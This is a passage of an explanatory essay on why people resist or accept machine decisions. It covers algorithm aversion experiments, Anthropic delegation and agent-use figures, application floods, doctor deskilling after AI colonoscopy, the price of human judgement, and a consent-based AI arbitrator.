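Experiments suggest why people resist machines making some decisions more than others. Wheeler and colleagues cite work by Castelo and others showing that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they see as subjective. Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels found similar resistance to algorithms making moral choices. They told 700 people that a health insurer might let an algorithm make certain decisions. The more morally relevant participants thought those decisions were, the more they intended to switch insurers, according to Chicago Booth. People expected an algorithm to maximise some outcome and a person to consider fairness and the details of the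 case.

The expectation that algorithms crudely maximise outcomes may become outdated. Dietvorst and Bartels published their work in 2021, when most people knew algorithms as software that ranked films or planned routes. A language model can discuss fairness and respond to the details of a case, though it may do this badly. People who object only to crude maximising may object less to such a system, but those who want a person to be answerable for the decision have no reason to change their minds.

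### Does reluctance fade with use?

In a 2019 survey by Lubars and Tan, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, none of 100 tasks had an average rating in favour of full automation. None of Wheeler's nine areas averaged close to full automation either. Comparing the two sets of results gives only weak evidence that people have since become more willing to accept automation, because Lubars and Tan used a different scale and had only about five answers per task in each version of their survey.

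Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate more of it, by 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Using AI may have increased their desire for automation, or people who already liked the idea of automating a task may have been the first to try it. The estimate compares people with equal trust in the AI, so if using AI increases the desire for automation mainly by increasing trust, the estimate leaves out most of that effect.

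Following the same people over time is more informative. For example, the radiologists whose hospitals introduced AI for blood clots overruled it much less often by the second year. However, they had no say in whether their hospitals bought the software, so their acceptance of it doesn't show that they wanted it.

Experience can also make people more reluctant to rely on machines. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still did better than humans. The term "algorithm aversion" originally referred to this finding. The reaction should be less common with more accurate machines, though one memorable mistake might still affect people more than many successes they barely notice.

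Some people rely less on AI because of what others will think. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), 450 US remote workers categorised images with the help of AI recommendations, and an evaluator's feedback could earn them a longer contract. They followed the recommendations less often, and did worse work, when the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. The experiment changed only what the evaluator could see, so it is good evidence that this visibility caused both effects. The result also suggests that reluctance could fall quickly once relying on AI is normal, because nobody would stand out by doing it.

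Customers react to disclosure too. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experimental studies, describes a trial in which chatbots sold financial services by phone. When customers did not know they were talking to a machine, the chatbots sold about as much as experienced salespeople. When customers were told at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%, and they described the chatbot as less knowledgeable, though it performed the same. The trial is at least six years old, and most people have talked to far better chatbots since. Repeating it would be one of the simplest ways to find out whether this reluctance has faded.

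The review also found that people readily accept machine advice, sometimes too readily, but dislike giving up the decision altogether. They may therefore accept an arrangement like the batch approvals in the hiring section, in which the machine in effect decides.

### How much people delegate now

What people do with AI is a useful check on what they say in surveys. Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude into those where the user works with the AI and those where the user hands over the task. In early 2025, 57% were collaborative and 43% were handed over, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the collaborative share had since fallen, then recovered to just over half. It was 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

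These figures show no steady move towards delegation in chats. But businesses also connect Claude directly to their own software, and most of that use was automated in the January report. The next report showed a sharp fall in automation, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified, so it is hard to draw any trend from the business figures.

Counting conversations can also miss growth in the share of decisions that machines make, which is the change that matters most. Suppose a user has one conversation about the wording of an email and another in which an AI agent sorts 500 invoices. Half of the conversations are collaborative, but the machine has made nearly all of the decisions. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).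 Anthropic makes AI, so it is hardly a typical company, but the same could happen elsewhere without any change in the share of conversations that are collaborative.

### When machines write more than people can read

Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This was more than people could check alone, so employees built tools to monitor the agents and used machines to help check the output.

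Employers and literary prizes face the same pressure from outside, because software makes it cheap to apply. A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose *N* similar people apply for a job that would be worth *V* more to each of them than their next best option. Each has a chance of 1/*N*, so applying is worthwhile as long as *V*/*N* is more than the cost of an application, *c*. Applications therefore rise until

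*N = V / c*

Suppose a job is worth an extra $4,000 and an application takes two hours, which the applicant values at $40 in total. About 100 people apply, because a 1% chance at $4,000 is worth $40. If software cuts the cost of applying to $4, about 1,000 people apply. At three minutes each, reading the applications takes 50 hours instead of five, and the employer still hires one person. Real applicants are not identical, and many don't calculate their chances, but anything that makes applications easier to write without making them easier to read tends to increase the employer's workload in this way.

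If the employer then uses software to sift applications, the problem can become self-reinforcing. Applicants learn what the software scores highly and use AI to produce it. The AI judges in the literary studies favoured AI-written stories, and sifting software with the same bias would put people who write their own applications at a disadvantage. More of them would then use AI, and the employer would learn less about applicants from their applications.

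An organisation can break this cycle by making applications scarce again. A prize could limit each writer to one entry, although it would have to stop people entering under several names. An employer could ask for a short supervised exercise, but this also discourages good applicants who have little time. Choosing at random which applications a person reads would be crude, but it would at least not reward people for tailoring their applications to a machine.

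### Losing the skill to decide

People can also get worse at decisions they share with a machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma about 28% of the time before the centres introduced AI and about 22% afterwards.

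The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. It also covered only a few months on either side of the change, a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to having the software look for them and paid less attention without it. Inattention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but a missed adenoma would be just as bad for the patient in either case.

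When reviewers lose skill, human review becomes less worthwhile, which can leave them with even less practice. Under the first section's rule for review, if reviewers catch half as many errors, the machine's chance of error must be twice as high before a review is worthwhile. An organisation that follows the rule will then send them fewer cases, and with less practice they may catch even fewer errors. Each step saves money, but the organisation could end up with nobody able to take over when the machine fails.

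Beginners are in a worse position than experts because they have no skill to fall back on. Sending easy cases to the machine and hard ones to people is often the best use of staff today, but beginners learn from the easy cases. Companies may also be training fewer beginners. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior jobs made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as its use of agents grew. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but less hiring. Neither study shows that expertise has declined, and a weak job market could also reduce hiring. But a firm that stops hiring juniors will have to find its future experts elsewhere.

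Some skills can be allowed to lapse, and few people regret that accountants have stopped doing long division by hand. Skill matters where somebody has to check the machine, replace it in an emergency or notice that its rule is wrong. In those jobs, an employer could have staff decide one in 20 cases, chosen at random, without the machine. That would keep them in practice and show whether they were getting worse. It would also make those decisions somewhat less accurate, and in medicine patients might reasonably object to being the practice cases.

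### Whether human judgement will become a luxury

Some people expect human judgement to become more valuable as machine judgement gets cheaper, much as handmade furniture costs more than factory-made furniture. There is some evidence for this. Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical expertise. James Riley thinks that some customers care about how a product was made as well as its price. The fall in chatbot sales shows that customers can act on this preference, at least when the human alternative is familiar.

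But as machines improve, insisting on a person also becomes more expensive. In the refund example from the first section, a fully human decision costs $4.90 more than a fully automated one, including the cost of errors. If the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the gap grows to $12.90. A customer willing to pay up to $8 to have a person decide would choose the person at the 5% error rate but the machine at 1%, even though the customer's preference for a person is as strong as before.

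How much people are paid for their part in decisions also depends on how scarce that part is. If people only want someone to listen to them and take responsibility, plenty of people could do that, including many whose other work has been automated, so pay for it need not rise. Expert judgement could become scarce if firms stop training experts, but employers would then be paying more for something they used to get cheaply. The strongest case for a rising price is when people want a particular person's judgement. The organisers of a book prize, for example, have only a few well-known novelists they can ask to judge it, and each of them can read only so many books.

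None of these surveys measured how much people would pay for a human decision when the machine is better. Wheeler and colleagues asked people what they would pay for the AI. The median was $10 for a one-off service, and 44% of answers were zero for mental health and emotional support. Someone who won't pay for a machine therapist might pay a great deal for a human one, or might not want therapy at all. A better test would offer people a real choice between a free machine decision and a human one at several prices, and tell them how often each is wrong.

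If human decisions become a luxury, it will do little harm that only the rich can afford a human travel agent. It would be much worse if only people with money could have a person decide their welfare claim or bail hearing, because those who couldn't pay would have no other government or court to go to.

### An AI arbitrator by consent

People who disagree about machine decisions don't always need a common rule. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings to settle disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI analyses the claims and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it becomes final. The decision is therefore machine-aided, and how much the human arbitrator contributes depends on whether they read the evidence or only the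 draft.

The public strongly dislikes the idea of automating hearing officers, but two building firms that want a quick answer about an unpaid invoice may not share that view. Their choice doesn't stop anyone else from having a human arbitrator. It also lets the association collect evidence on accuracy, for example by having human arbitrators decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's draft.

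The firms that volunteer are probably those that care least about having a person decide, so a high satisfaction rate among them would be weak evidence of how others would feel. Like the applicants who chose an AI interviewer, they may also be choosing convenience. Consent also means less when the alternatives are poor. Two companies with lawyers can negotiate over who hears their dispute, but a customer who clicks "accept" on a phone contract usually can't. If the small print named an AI arbitrator, the customer would have legally agreed to it without actually choosing it.

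The option of a human arbitrator can gradually disappear even when parties are free to choose it. If most choose the AI, fewer human arbitrators will get regular work, and those who remain may charge more and have longer waiting lists. The next pair of firms could still choose a person, but on worse terms than the first pair turned down.
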